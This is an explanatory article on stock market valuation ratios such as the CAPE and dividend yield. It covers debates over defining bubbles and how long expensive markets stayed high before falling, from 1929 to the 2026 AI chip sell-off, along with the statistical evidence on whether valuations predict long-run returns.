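# Why Stock Markets Can Look Overvalued for Years: Valuation Indicators and the Timing of Market Bubbles

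## What do valuation indicators measure, and when is a market overvalued?

A stock market valuation indicator compares share prices with company profits, the cash that companies pay out, or the output of the whole economy. Economists and investors use such indicators to judge whether a market is cheap or expensive and what it is likely to return over the following years. US figures go back to the 1870s. A well-known weakness of these indicators is that a market can look expensive for years while prices keep climbing.

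The economists John Campbell and Robert Shiller ran into this weakness after they testified to the Federal Reserve Board, the governing body of the US central bank, on 3 December 1996. They said that share prices were very high relative to dividends and profits and that the long-run outlook was therefore poor. By early 2001, the market was 80% above its level on the day of the testimony, after inflation, and they repeated the warning in *Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook*. Two decades later, Fortune (2021) reported that Shiller's preferred ratio was signalling danger, with the S&P 500 index of large US companies at 4,385. On 4 December 2026, after a rough autumn, the index closed at 7,301.65, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026), a gain of 67% before dividends and without adjusting for inflation.

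Whether such warnings were wrong depends on what exactly they claimed, and the ratios behind them support some claims much better than others.

### The ratios

A share is a part of the ownership of a company, and its price is what a buyer last paid for it. Earnings are the company's profits, usually given per share and per year. A dividend is cash the company pays its shareholders. An index such as the S&P 500 combines many share prices into one number, and analysts calculate earnings and dividends for the index as if it were a single share.

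The price-earnings ratio is the price divided by the past year's earnings. At a ratio of 20, a buyer pays $20 for each dollar of yearly profit. The dividend-price ratio, or dividend yield, is dividends divided by the price, so a low figure marks an expensive market. Market value to GDP, which the investor Warren Buffett made popular in 2001, is the total value of a country's listed shares divided by its yearly output. If shares are worth $60 trillion in an economy that produces $30 trillion, the ratio is 200%. This measure needs no profit figures, but it compares companies that earn money all over the world with the output of one country.

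The price-earnings ratio is erratic when it is based on a single year's earnings. Profits in a recession can fall much further than prices, so the ratio rises sharply when shares have become cheap. It reached 123 in the first quarter of 2009, near the bottom of the crash that followed the financial crisis, compared with a historical mean of about 15, according to GuruFocus' *Shiller PE*, a data vendor's guide. Anyone who sold because of that high ratio would have missed one of the best times in recent history to buy. Campbell and Shiller point to smaller spikes of the same kind in 1922, 1934 and 1992, each a year after a slump in profits. A profit boom lowers the ratio and makes shares look cheap.

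In their 1934 textbook *Security Analysis*, Benjamin Graham and David Dodd advised investors to average earnings over "not less than five years, preferably seven or ten years". Campbell and Shiller followed this advice in a 1988 paper and also adjusted the earnings for inflation. The result is the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE), which is the inflation-adjusted price divided by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years.

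Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose an index stands at 1,350 and has had the earnings below, all in today's money. (If companies earned $40 in year 1, when the general price level was a fifth lower, that counts as $50.)

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings ($) | 50 | 52 | 55 | 58 | 20 | 45 | 60 | 63 | 66 | 71 |

The ten figures add up to 540, so average earnings are 54 and the CAPE is 1,350 / 54 = 25. The ordinary price-earnings ratio, which uses only year 10's earnings, is 19. If a recession in year 11 cuts earnings to 18 and the index to 1,080, with no inflation, the ordinary ratio rises to 60, although shares cost 20% less than before. The ten-year window drops year 1 and adds year 11, which lowers average earnings only to 50.8, so the CAPE correctly falls with the share price, to 21.3. In early 2009 the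 actual CAPE was 13.3, its lowest in decades.

Whether a CAPE of 25 is high or low depends on the baseline, the level a forecaster treats as normal. Campbell and Shiller used averages from more than a century of US data as their baseline, and at the start of 2000 the market was far from those averages on every measure.

| Ratio | US average since 1872 | Start of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Price to last year's earnings | 14.5 | 29.6 |
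| Dividend-price ratio | 4.65% | 1.2% |
| Price to ten-year average earnings | 16.0 | 44.9 |

How far the CAPE is above normal depends heavily on how much history the baseline covers. *Shiller CAPE Ratio* (Leger, 2026) compares the September 2026 reading of 40.3 with a ten-year average of 32.6. The reading is 24% above that average, 47% above the recent 20-year average of 27.5 that GuruFocus prefers, and 132% above the long-run mean of 17.39 reported by the data site Multpl.

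### Where returns come from

Someone who buys a share and later sells it receives dividends plus the change in price. The price, in turn, equals earnings multiplied by the price-earnings ratio, so it can change only if one of those two changes. For a single year, with *P* for price, *D* for dividend, *E* for earnings and *V* for the valuation ratio *P*/*E*:

1 + return = (*P*₁ + *D*₁) / *P*₀, and *P*₁ / *P*₀ = (*E*₁ / *E*₀) × (*V*₁ / *V*₀)

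If the yearly changes are small, their products hardly matter, and this becomes:

**return ≈ dividend yield + earnings growth + change in the valuation ratio**

Over *T* years, the last term is (*V*_T / *V*₀)^(1/*T*) − 1, the ratio's yearly rate of change. Because this breakdown is accounting, it holds in both calm markets and manias, whatever investors believe. People who disagree about future returns must therefore disagree about at least one of the three terms.

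Advisor Perspectives' *CAPE Fear* (2018) applied this formula to the US market of autumn 2017, when the CAPE passed 32 against a long-run norm of 16.6. The dividend yield was 2.0%, and inflation-adjusted earnings per share had grown by 1.5% a year since 1871. If the CAPE were the same ten years later, investors would earn 3.5% a year after inflation. If it fell to 23, they would earn 0.3%. By the same formula, they would lose roughly 3% a year if it returned to 16.6. The article described 3.5% as the most that investors could reasonably hope for, on the grounds that there was no reason to expect the ratio to rise further. The ratio instead rose from 32 to 40.3 in about nine years, which added about 2.6 percentage points a year to returns.

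The identity also shows that a high ratio can return to normal without a crash. Suppose the invented index, with its CAPE of 25, has a normal CAPE of 16. The index could fall by 36%, to 864, or it could just keep pace with inflation while average real earnings rose by 56%. That rise would take 30 years at 1.5% growth a year, or a little over eleven at 4%. Inflation can also bring the ratio down if the index doesn't keep pace with it. If the index stayed at 1,350 while consumer prices rose by 3% a year and real earnings by 1.5%, the ratio would be back at 16 in about ten years. Although the quoted index would not have fallen, shareholders would have lost about a quarter of their purchasing power, before dividends.

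The ratio might also never return to its average. The US dividend-price ratio fell below its average in the 1980s and was still below it when Campbell and Shiller wrote in 2001. They found that, in US history, mostly price changes had brought the ratio back, but they did not expect valuations to return all the way to their traditional levels.

### Four claims in one word

People who call a market overvalued may mean that prices are high by historical standards, that future returns will be low, that the market is in a bubble, or that a fall is near. Each claim needs different evidence.

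Anyone can check whether prices are high by historical standards by comparing a valuation ratio with a chosen baseline. Forecasting low returns also requires a view on growth and on where the ratio will end up, although a high price already reduces future returns by lowering the dividend yield. To call the market a bubble, one has to judge what the shares' future payments are worth. Predicting that a fall is near requires information about timing, which a price-to-earnings ratio does not contain.

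A share can be expensive without being mispriced. If it pays $4.50 a year, growing by 1.5% annually, investors who require a 6% return will pay $100 for it (a yield of 4.5% plus growth of 1.5%). If they become content with 4%, they will pay $180, because a yield of 2.5% is now enough. The price is then high against history and future returns will be low, but nobody has made a mistake and the price doesn't have to fall. The fund manager Cliff Asness, whom Alpha Architect (2013) quotes, wanted to keep "bubble" for "a price that no reasonable future outcome can justify", and complained that people apply it to assets that are merely expensive. Leger distinguishes low returns from a crash. A CAPE-based model in that article forecasts a return of just 1.3% a year for the S&P 500 over the next 16 years, before inflation, but Leger denies that a high CAPE signals an imminent crash.

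In their 1996 testimony, Campbell and Shiller made a claim about long-run returns, and they said at the time that short-run returns are hard to forecast. They did not predict that a fall was near. The 80% rise that followed would have refuted such a prediction, but it is weaker evidence against their long-run claim, which can be tested only over a longer period.

### Fama's objection to the word "bubble"

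The economist Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize with Shiller and Lars Peter Hansen, doubts that "bubble" is a useful term. His Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (Fama, 2013), defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) quote this definition in *Bubbles for Fama* and set out to test it. For the decline to be predictable, somebody must be able to tell beforehand that it is coming, using a rule that works repeatedly. A price rise followed by a fall is not enough, since that happens to any risky asset from time to time.

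Fama argues that nobody has shown this. *Fama on bubbles* (Engsted, 2014) summarizes the evidence from the lecture, in which forecasts of US market returns based on dividend yields were never far enough below zero to be reliably negative. Fama also suspects that people known for spotting bubbles owe their reputations to selection. He says in WABE's *What's A Bubble?* that after each crash the media find someone who predicted it, and nobody checks that person's other predictions to see whether they were just lucky. According to Greenwood and colleagues, Fama also points out that prices doubled after the 1996 warning before they eventually fell.

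Shiller (2014) instead defines a bubble as a kind of epidemic. News of rising prices excites investors, the excitement spreads from person to person along with stories that seem to justify the prices, and more people buy, partly out of envy, despite doubts about what the investment is worth. Cochrane (2013), an economist on Fama's side of this dispute, objects that this is a theory of why bubbles happen, whereas a definition would give the pattern in the data by which an observer could recognise one. The objection seems fair on this point, because Shiller gives no number that separates an epidemic from justified enthusiasm.

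But Fama's definition has a fault too, because it makes predictability part of the meaning. Engsted points out that economists have long had a precise concept of a "rational bubble" that doesn't require predictability. In it the price is *P* = *F* + *B*, where *F* is the present value of expected dividends and *B* is an extra amount that people pay only because they expect to sell it on. For investors to hold the share willingly, *B* must grow on average at the return they require. If that return is 7% and *B* has a 10% chance of vanishing each year, it must grow by about 19% in every year that it survives, since 0.9 × 1.19 ≈ 1.07. Such a bubble will almost certainly burst at some point, but no one can predict when, and its holders earn a normal return on average. Fama's failure to find predictable declines is therefore no evidence against a bubble of this kind. Engsted also doubts that declines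 are entirely unpredictable, and cites Campbell and Shiller's 2001 forecast of negative real returns over ten years.

A definition of a bubble that leaves open when it will end is more useful for forecasting than Fama's. Under this definition, a bubble is a period in which the hope of selling at a higher price keeps prices above what expected future payments to shareholders justify. Anyone who predicts when a bubble will end still has to meet Fama's challenge.

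### Corrections and the baseline

A correction is a fall of at least 10% from a recent high. Lichtenberg (2026), in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, reported that the S&P 500 entered one on 20 November 2026, when it closed at 6,918.45, more than 10% below its 6 October record. Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026) observed the same day that the CAPE was still very high, and quoted Fox, a journalist, who distinguished a mere "correction" from years of falling valuations.

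The arithmetic supports Fox's point. If prices fell 10% from a CAPE of 40.3 and average earnings didn't change, the CAPE would be about 36, still twice its long-run mean of 17.39. Prices would have to fall 57% to bring it down to that mean. A 20% fall, the usual threshold for a bear market, would bring the CAPE to about 32. That is still far above the long-run mean but slightly below the ten-year average that Leger uses, so two forecasters could disagree about whether valuations had returned to normal.

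Most corrections do not go even that far. Lichtenberg quotes Chris Larkin, head of trading at the broker E*Trade, who counted 15 corrections from record highs since 1983, five of which became bear markets. A correction and a return to the long-run baseline are therefore very different predictions, even when both are based on the same CAPE chart. By 4 December the S&P 500 was already 5.5% above its close of 20 November.

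## How long have high readings lasted before prices fell?

Investors get a warning when a valuation ratio first passes some level, so the wait for a fall starts there. Shiller (2005), in *Irrational Exuberance*, instead counts from the peak, which makes falls look easy to time even though nobody can recognise a peak until later. After the peak of September 1929, US share prices fell 81% in real terms (after inflation) by June 1932, and they did not regain their old real level until December 1958. After the peak of January 1966, they fell 56% by December 1974 and did not recover until May 1992.

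The table below uses a CAPE of 30 as the warning level where possible, because the US market has rarely been that expensive. According to Fortune (2019), the CAPE has passed 30 in only three periods, the latest beginning in the summer of 2017. A blog post, *Winding roads that seem to beckon you* (2018), dates the first two to August–September 1929 and June 1997–March 2002. The CAPE never reached 30 in the 1950s and 1960s, so the warning for those years is a dividend yield below 4.65%, Campbell and Shiller's long-run average. For Japan, the warning is the first year-end when the shares on Tokyo's main market were worth more than the country's annual output.

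| Warning | First month | Months to peak | Gain to peak | Later low | Low compared with price at warning | Same, after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, CAPE above 30 | Aug 1929 | 1 | 4% | June 1932 | 84% below | 80% below |
| US, dividend yield below 4.65% | Jan 1955 | 216 | 233% | Dec 1974 | 88% above | 3% below |
| Japan, market value above GDP | Dec 1988 | 12 | 29% | March 2009 | 77% below | about 80% below |
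| US, CAPE above 30 | June 1997 | 38 | 70% | March 2009 | 14% below | 35% below |
| US, CAPE above 30 | July 2017 | 111 so far | over 210% | none yet | – | – |

The US prices are monthly averages of daily closes, which is how Shiller compiled his series, according to the data site DataHub. The exception is the October 2026 record, which is a single day's close. The Japanese figures are closing levels of the Nikkei 225. None of the figures include dividends.

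The CAPE rose above 30 one month before the 1929 peak, about three years before the peak of the 1990s boom, and at least nine years before any peak in the current case. Three cases are far too few to establish a typical wait.

### What a threshold of 30 gets wrong

The wait in 1929 was short partly because the threshold used here is a CAPE of 30. The highest CAPE before the 1920s boom was 25.2, in June 1901, and the market had passed that level by January 1929 at the latest. Prices then rose another 26% by September. Missing that gain would hardly have mattered to someone who sold in January, because the 1932 low was 81% below the January price.

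A threshold of 30 also misses some of the worst periods to own shares. The CAPE peaked at 24.1 in January 1966, before the 56% real fall. It stood at 27 ahead of the financial crisis, according to Fortune (2021), and the S&P 500 then lost 57% between October 2007 and March 2009. A lower threshold would have caught both declines, but the CAPE would have crossed it earlier in the 1990s, making the wait before prices fell longer.

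The 1901 peak shows that a market can become cheap without a crash. By June 1920, shares had lost 67% of their real value, but the index itself had fallen only 7%, from 8.50 to 7.92, according to the monthly prices in DQYDJ's *S&P 500 Earnings Yield History Tool*. Inflation during and after the First World War caused almost all of the real loss. Shiller calculates that investors earned 4.4% a year after inflation, including dividends, in the ten years after the peak, so a warning in 1901 would have looked mistaken for at least a decade. Over twenty years, they earned −0.2% a year.

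### Twenty years without a return to the average

Campbell and Shiller found that the US dividend-price ratio had crossed its average 29 times since 1872, at intervals of one to twenty years. The longest interval ran from 1955 to 1975. An investor who took the low ratio in January 1955 as a warning would have seen prices more than triple over the next eighteen years. Even at their low in December 1974, prices were still 88% above their January 1955 level.

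After inflation, however, the market at the end of 1974 was 3% below its level at the warning, because consumer prices had almost doubled since 1955. Whether the warning eventually came true therefore depends on whether prices are measured in dollars or purchasing power. Either way, investors had to wait twenty years to find out, and shareholders collected dividends throughout.

The yield fell below 4.65% again in 1984 and has stayed below that level since, even at the market low of March 2009, partly because companies now return much of their cash by buying their own shares. The S&P 500 averaged about 166 in January 1984, fell to about 151 that July, and was near 7,300 by December 2026. An investor who waited for the old average yield before buying would have stayed out of the market for 42 years.

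### After the warning of December 1996

The S&P 500 closed at 748 on 3 December 1996, the day Campbell and Shiller testified to the Federal Reserve Board. Two days later Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, used the phrase "irrational exuberance" at a dinner in Washington. According to Shiller, share prices then dropped 3.2% in Tokyo, 2.9% in Hong Kong and 4% in Frankfurt, and the Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies was down 2.3% early the next morning. The S&P 500 ended that day only 0.6% lower. Seven months later, Greenspan had reportedly become optimistic about a "new era".

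| Date | S&P 500 close | Change since 3 December 1996 | Same, after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2000 (peak) | 1,527 | +104% | +89% |
| 9 October 2002 (low) | 777 | +4% | −9% |
| 9 October 2007 (peak) | 1,565 | +109% | +59% |
| 9 March 2009 (low) | 677 | −10% | −33% |

The index dipped slightly below 748 at times between December 1996 and April 1997. It doubled in the 40 months after the testimony, then lost almost half its value without falling back to 748. It closed below that level again on only about ten trading days, all in February and March 2009, more than twelve years after the warning. By then, dividends had more than made up for the 10% fall in price, though not for inflation. An investor who sold on the day of the testimony and did not buy back during the early dips had only those few days in 2009, in the middle of a banking crisis, to do so at a lower price.

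In early 2001, Campbell and Shiller reported an 80% real rise, but that figure fits January 2000 better. The index averaged 1,331 in December 2000, which was 78% higher in nominal terms than on the day of the testimony, but only about 62% higher after inflation.

They had warned about the long run, so ten years is a fairer test. By December 2006, the index was almost 50% higher than in December 1996 after inflation, even before counting dividends, which is hard to reconcile with a poor long-run outlook. The warning they repeated in early 2001 was much more accurate. Fortune (2021) gives the index as 1,331 in December 2000, 1,262 five years later and 1,241 ten years later. After inflation, the ten-year loss was about 26%. Their argument was the same both times, but prices were much higher the second time, and the ten years from 2001 included two crashes but not the boom that preceded them.

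### Japan in the 1980s

Among big economies, Japan had the largest bubble of the period. The Nikkei 225 rose from 13,113 at the end of 1985 to 38,916 at the end of 1989. Shares on Tokyo's main market were worth roughly 90% of Japan's yearly output at the end of 1987, about 120% a year later, and about 140% at the peak.

An investor who sold because of the end-1988 figure missed a gain of 29% before prices began to fall only a year later. Other measures were high much earlier. By the end of 1986, Tokyo's ordinary price-earnings ratio was already above 40, more than double the usual US level, and the Nikkei stood at 18,701. The index doubled over the next three years. There was also little history to judge such figures by. The Japanese CAPE series in Global Financial Data's *GFD CAPE Ratio Additions* begins only in 1966, compared with 1881 for the United States.

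The Nikkei reached its low of 7,055 in March 2009, more than nineteen years after its peak. That was 77% below its level at the end of 1988 and 62% below its level at the end of 1986, so investors who had sold on either warning could buy back at much lower prices. The index did not close above its 1989 high until February 2024. Americans who sold in December 1996 were also right that shares were expensive, but they got a far worse chance to buy back. The size of the eventual fall matters as much as the length of the wait, and investors cannot tell either from the ratio on the day of the warning.

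### Four falls since 2017

The S&P 500 averaged 2,454 in July 2017, when the CAPE reached 30. Since then the index has fallen by roughly a fifth or more four times and recovered to new highs each time. It has closed below that July average only on some days in August 2017 and a handful of times around the end of 2018 and in March 2020.

| Fall | Decline in the S&P 500 | Lowest monthly CAPE (approximate) | Further fall needed to reach 17.39 |
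|---|---|---|---|
| September–December 2018 | 20% | 28 | 38% |
| February–March 2020 | 34% | 25 | 30% |
| January–October 2022 | 25% | 27 | 36% |
| February–April 2025 | 19% | 32 | 46% |

None of these falls brought the CAPE back to its long-run mean of 17.39. It came closest in the pandemic crash of 2020, when it fell to about 21 on the worst day, but prices were back at a record within five months. The decline in 2022 was slower, and high inflation helped bring the ratio down. YCharts' *S&P 500 Shiller CAPE Ratio* shows the ratio falling from 38.30 in December 2021 to 33.89 the following April. It reached about 27 in October, still well above average.

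Even the dot-com crash did not bring the CAPE down to its long-run average. Shiller notes that the S&P 500 had lost half its real value by March 2003, yet the CAPE was still in the mid-20s when he was writing the second edition of his book. The ratio did not fall below its average until the crash of 2008 and 2009, when it reached a low of 13.3, and it was back above the average before the end of 2009. An investor who waits for the long-run average before buying has had one chance since the early 1990s, lasting less than a year.

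Some warnings since 2017 were followed by lower prices within two years. Fortune warned in January 2021, with the index at 3,853 and the CAPE at 35.13, and again in June, with the index at 4,239. Tully (2021), in *A key stock market metric, Robert Shiller’s CAPE ratio*, gave a third warning in November, with the index near 4,700 and the CAPE at 38.58 according to YCharts. The market peaked two months later, and by October 2022 the index had dropped to 3,577, below its level at all three warnings. Readers who sold in January 2021 could then have bought back 7% cheaper, and those who sold in November 24% cheaper, but at a CAPE of about 27. Those who held out for the CAPE to return to its old average were still waiting in December 2026, when the index was 89% above its January 2021 level.

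### The AI boom and the autumn of 2026

The rise since 2022 has come largely from companies that make or use artificial intelligence, especially makers of chips for AI data centres. Leger reports that the CAPE had reached 40.3 by the autumn of 2026, a level not seen since the dot-com boom. Multpl's figure for June was higher, at 41.43, close to the record of 44.19 set in December 1999.

The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, had already lost 12% in two sessions around the start of July, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*. The Dow hit a record at the same time because investors were moving money from chips into other shares. The boom continued after this fall, and the S&P 500 set its own record on 6 October.

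Autumn was worse for chip shares, which fell more than 10% in October and again in November, the first time since 2008 that they had done so in two consecutive months (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). The sharpest drop came on 5 November, when the chip index fell as much as 11.2% during the day. Investors worried that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres, and they were uneasy about how companies were financing these projects and what the spending would earn (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put around 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk. The Nasdaq Composite, which has a large share of technology companies, closed 5.52% lower that day, its biggest fall in 19 months,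 and entered a correction (Radar Digital, *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff*, 2026).

A rebound then carried the chip index above 10,000 on 3 December. The next day it fell 6.4%, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*. The Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, in *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026), attributed the sell-off to reports that OpenAI was behind its revenue target for the quarter. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below plan. The chip maker Nvidia, whose shares fell almost 8%, also confirmed that it would file its quarterly report late after finding a material weakness in its financial controls. The Nasdaq closed at 24,187, slightly below its 5 November close.

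All this has barely changed the market's overall valuation. In April, when the S&P 500 was at 6,967, GuruFocus put the CAPE at 38.7. In early December the index was at about 7,300, at least 5% below its October record. Allowing for some growth in average earnings, the CAPE was probably still near 39.

A fall of this size could be the start of a long decline or another interruption like the four before it. The dot-com peak was just as hard to recognise at the time. The Nasdaq lost about a third of its value between 10 March and 14 April 2000, but the S&P 500 recovered over the summer and closed on 1 September within half a percent of its March high. Over the next two years, the S&P 500 lost almost half its value.

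## How much do valuations predict, and how far ahead?

When a valuation ratio returns to its average, either the price has changed or the dividends or earnings have. If share prices follow a random walk, meaning that nobody can predict their changes, then changes in dividends must bring the dividend yield back to its average, and unusually fast dividend growth should follow a low yield.

Campbell and Shiller tested this on US data going back to 1872. They fitted straight lines (regressions) relating the ratio each January to later outcomes, adjusted for inflation. The table gives the R-squared of each line, the share of the variation in the outcome that the starting ratio accounts for.

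| Starting ratio and horizon | Growth in dividends or average earnings | Price growth | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio, until it next crosses its average | 0.25% | 63% | – |
| Dividend-price ratio, one year | 13% | under 1% | – |
| Dividend-price ratio, ten years | 1% | 9% | 16% |
| CAPE, ten years | 5% | 30% | 40% |

When the dividend yield moved back to its average of 4.65%, nearly all of the adjustment came from prices. Whenever the yield started below 3.4%, real share prices were lower by the time it returned to that average. Over a single year, the yield has some power to predict dividends, which are fairly predictable a few quarters ahead, but almost none to predict prices. Over ten years, the CAPE is a much better predictor than the dividend yield. It did not predict growth in output per hour worked, although people often justify high share prices by pointing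 to future productivity.

These figures are sensitive to the sample period. The 1998 edition of the same study reported an R-squared of 37% for the CAPE and ten-year price growth, as *Value Matters* (Angelini, Bormetti and colleagues, 2012) notes. Adding three more years of data, all from the boom, lowered it to 30%.

### Why nobody can use the 63%

The most impressive number in the table describes price changes up to the next crossing, which could be one year away or twenty, and nobody knows in advance which. In January 2000, when the yield was 1.2%, the line implied that real share prices would be about 80% lower at the next crossing. A fall that large within one year would have been the worst crash in US history, while over twenty years it would have been a decline of about 8% a year, with many chances to sell along the way.

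The 63% also excludes every warning that has not yet come true, because the calculation stops at January 1983, the last January after which the yield returned to its average. The forecast of an 80% loss, based on the yield in January 2000, has not yet come true after almost 27 years.

Campbell and Shiller tested whether the good fit is an artefact of ending each window exactly when the ratio is back at its average. They generated 100,000 artificial histories in which prices follow a random walk and the dividend yield keeps returning to its average. The slope of the line for prices averaged 0.18 in these histories and never reached the 1.25 of the real data, so the adjustment through prices is not an artefact. However, the simulation assumes that the yield always returns to its average, which has been in doubt since the 1980s.

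### Why the fit improves with the horizon

Valuations predict ten-year returns better than one-year returns because valuation ratios change slowly. An expensive market usually stays expensive for years, so its returns tend to be slightly lower each year. Over a decade, these small effects add up, while good and bad luck partly cancel out.

Suppose that the ratio is *x* above its average and that this changes the coming year's expected return by *b* × *x*. If a fraction *p* of the gap survives each year, the effect in the second year is *b* × *p* × *x*, in the third *b* × *p*² × *x*, and so on. Over *k* years the effects add up to:

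*b* × *x* × (1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*^(*k*−1)) = *b* × *x* × (1 − *p*^*k*) / (1 − *p*)

R-squared is the variance of the predictable part divided by the variance of the whole return. The variance of the predictable part grows with the square of the sum above. If returns in different years are close to independent, the variance of the whole return grows in proportion to *k*. Therefore:

**R²(*k* years) ≈ R²(one year) × [(1 − *p*^*k*) / (1 − *p*)]² / *k***

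With *p* = 0.95 and *k* = 10, the fraction in square brackets is 8.03. Its square is 64.4, and dividing by 10 gives 6.4, so a one-year R-squared of 2% becomes about 13% at ten years. Both rows of the next table start from 2%.

| Horizon in years | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.95 | 2.0% | 3.8% | 8.2% | 12.9% | 16.5% | 13.6% |
| *p* = 0.80 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 1.0% |

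The fit eventually worsens again, because today's ratio has little bearing on returns several decades from now. A lot depends on *p*, and estimates of it differ. Campbell and Shiller estimated it at 0.81 for the dividend yield between 1872 and 1997, while Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2005), in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, estimated it at 0.953 for 1926–2004.

The formula is only an approximation, and it fails when the one-year R-squared is large. With *p* = 0.95, a one-year R-squared of 20% would give an impossible 129% over ten years. The formula works quite well for small values. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, report that the inverse of the CAPE accounts for 1.36% of the variation in monthly returns above the interest on Treasury bills. If 99% of the gap survives each month, the formula gives 14.6% for twelve months,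 compared with the 13.6% they measured for annual returns.

R-squared also rises with the horizon when returns are unpredictable. Boudoukh and colleagues simulated 100,000 histories of 75 years each, using a valuation ratio that changed little from year to year and had no influence on returns. Any chance relation in the one-year data carried over into the longer windows, because the ratio moved so slowly and neighboring windows shared most of their returns. Where the one-year R-squared was more than negligible, the five-year R-squared was on average 4.6 times as large. In the real data for the dividend yield, R-squared rose from 5.2% over one year to 20.8% over five, a factor of 4.0.

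A better fit at longer horizons is therefore hardly any extra evidence, because the ten-year relation largely follows from the one-year relation, whether that is real or a fluke. When Boudoukh and colleagues tested horizons of one to five years together, they got p-values of 0.18 for the dividend yield and 0.39 for the earnings yield. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if nothing is predictable, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. A payout measure that also counts share buybacks and new share issues passed the test easily.

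### Fourteen decades

The CAPE series begins in 1881, so it contains more than 1,600 ten-year periods if a new one starts every month. But neighbouring periods share 119 of their 120 months, and the record has only 14 complete decades that don't overlap. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson, in an abstract discussed in Quantpedia's *Problems with a Long Horizon Predictability*, conclude that overlapping periods add only marginal information and that the usual corrections for overlap have made the evidence look much stronger than it is.

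Fourteen decades of data are too few to distinguish a weak relation from a very strong one. By a rough calculation, if an R-squared of 40% came from 14 independent observations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 76%, which just excludes zero.

Limited samples can also make dividend yields seem to predict returns when they don't, a bias the economist Robert Stambaugh worked out in full in 1999. Suppose again that returns are unpredictable. When the price jumps by chance, the return is high and the dividend yield drops at the same moment. The highest yields in a sample are followed by lower ones simply because they are the highest, and yields usually drop because prices rise. An analyst looking back will therefore tend to see good returns after high yields, even though the yields did not predict them.

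This bias is large. In simulations by Boudoukh and colleagues, where the true slope was zero, the estimated one-year slope averaged 0.055. The slope in the real data was 0.131, so chance and bias alone would produce about two fifths of it. According to Cochrane's *The Dog That Did Not Bark* (2007), the correction raised the p-value in Stambaugh's monthly data from 6% to 17% for 1927–1996 and from 2% to 15% for 1952–1996.

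The CAPE still seems to help predict returns after a correction of this kind. Angelini and colleagues found this when they applied one to US data from 1871 to 2012 and compared the result with 10,000 reshuffled histories in which returns were unpredictable.

### The missing dividend growth

Cochrane accepts that the evidence from returns alone is weak, but thinks critics have overlooked the evidence from dividend growth. Dividend yields vary a lot. If they don't predict returns, they must predict dividend growth, because otherwise nothing would bring them back to their average. Anyone who believes returns are unpredictable must therefore explain why dividend growth looks unpredictable too.

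Some numbers make this concrete. Take a dividend yield that is 10% above its average, say 4.4% instead of 4%. If returns were unpredictable, Cochrane's estimates imply that dividends should grow about 0.9 percentage points more slowly than usual over the next year. In the US data for 1927–2004 they grew about 0.1 points faster, which is statistically indistinguishable from no difference at all. Cochrane then simulated a world with unpredictable returns. A return slope as large as the real one turned up in about 20% of the samples, which is no evidence to speak of. Dividend growth as unresponsive as in the real data turned up in only 1–2% of them. (The title refers to the Sherlock Holmes story in which the clue is a dog that stayed silent.)

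This is probably the best statistical argument that valuations matter for returns, and it doesn't rely on overlapping ten-year periods. It does assume that the yield keeps returning to a stable average. A permanent change in how companies pay their shareholders would weaken the argument, because a yield that has shifted permanently doesn't have to predict anything.

Evidence from outside the United States is less favourable. Campbell and Shiller looked at twelve countries over a four-year horizon, with data starting around 1970. Australia, Canada and the UK resembled the United States. In France, Germany, Italy, Sweden and Switzerland, high dividend yields came before weak dividend growth and had little relation to later prices, as the random-walk theory requires. Japan and Spain showed some of both patterns, and the Netherlands showed neither. These results are weak evidence because they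 rest on less than thirty years of data, but they give some reason not to assume that the American pattern holds in every stock market.

### Forecasts without hindsight

All the regressions so far use the whole record, so the line that "predicts" the 1930s also depends on data from the 1990s. In an out-of-sample test, the forecaster fits the line only to the data that existed at the time, makes one forecast, and repeats this as new data arrive. The competing forecast is the average return up to that date. The score is:

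out-of-sample R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared errors of the average)

A score of zero means the model did no better than the plain average, and a negative score means the forecaster would have done better ignoring valuations.

Goyal and Welch's *Predicting the Equity Premium With Dividend Ratios* (2002) found that dividend ratios predicted the equity premium no better than its historical average did, and that any remaining predictive power came from just two years, 1974 and 1975. Welch and Goyal's *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2008) extended the test to many other variables. It found that these models had predicted poorly for 30 years, both on the data used to fit them and on later data, and would not have helped an investor time the market.

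Campbell and Thompson replied that a sensible investor would not follow a fitted line blindly. In the early 1930s, for instance, shares were cheap, but the line had the wrong slope and implied that they would do worse than Treasury bills. They therefore imposed restrictions from theory. In the strictest version nothing is fitted at all, and the forecast of the return above Treasury bills is just the smoothed earnings yield (the inverse of the CAPE). These are their out-of-sample scores for annual returns:

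| Forecast based on | 1927–1956 | 1956–1980 | 1980–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio, fitted line | 10.0% | 9.5% | −16.2% |
| Earnings yield, fitted line | 7.5% | 5.1% | −6.1% |
| Smoothed earnings yield, fitted line | 12.5% | 4.9% | −8.9% |
| Smoothed earnings yield, nothing fitted | 10.5% | 3.7% | 1.3% |

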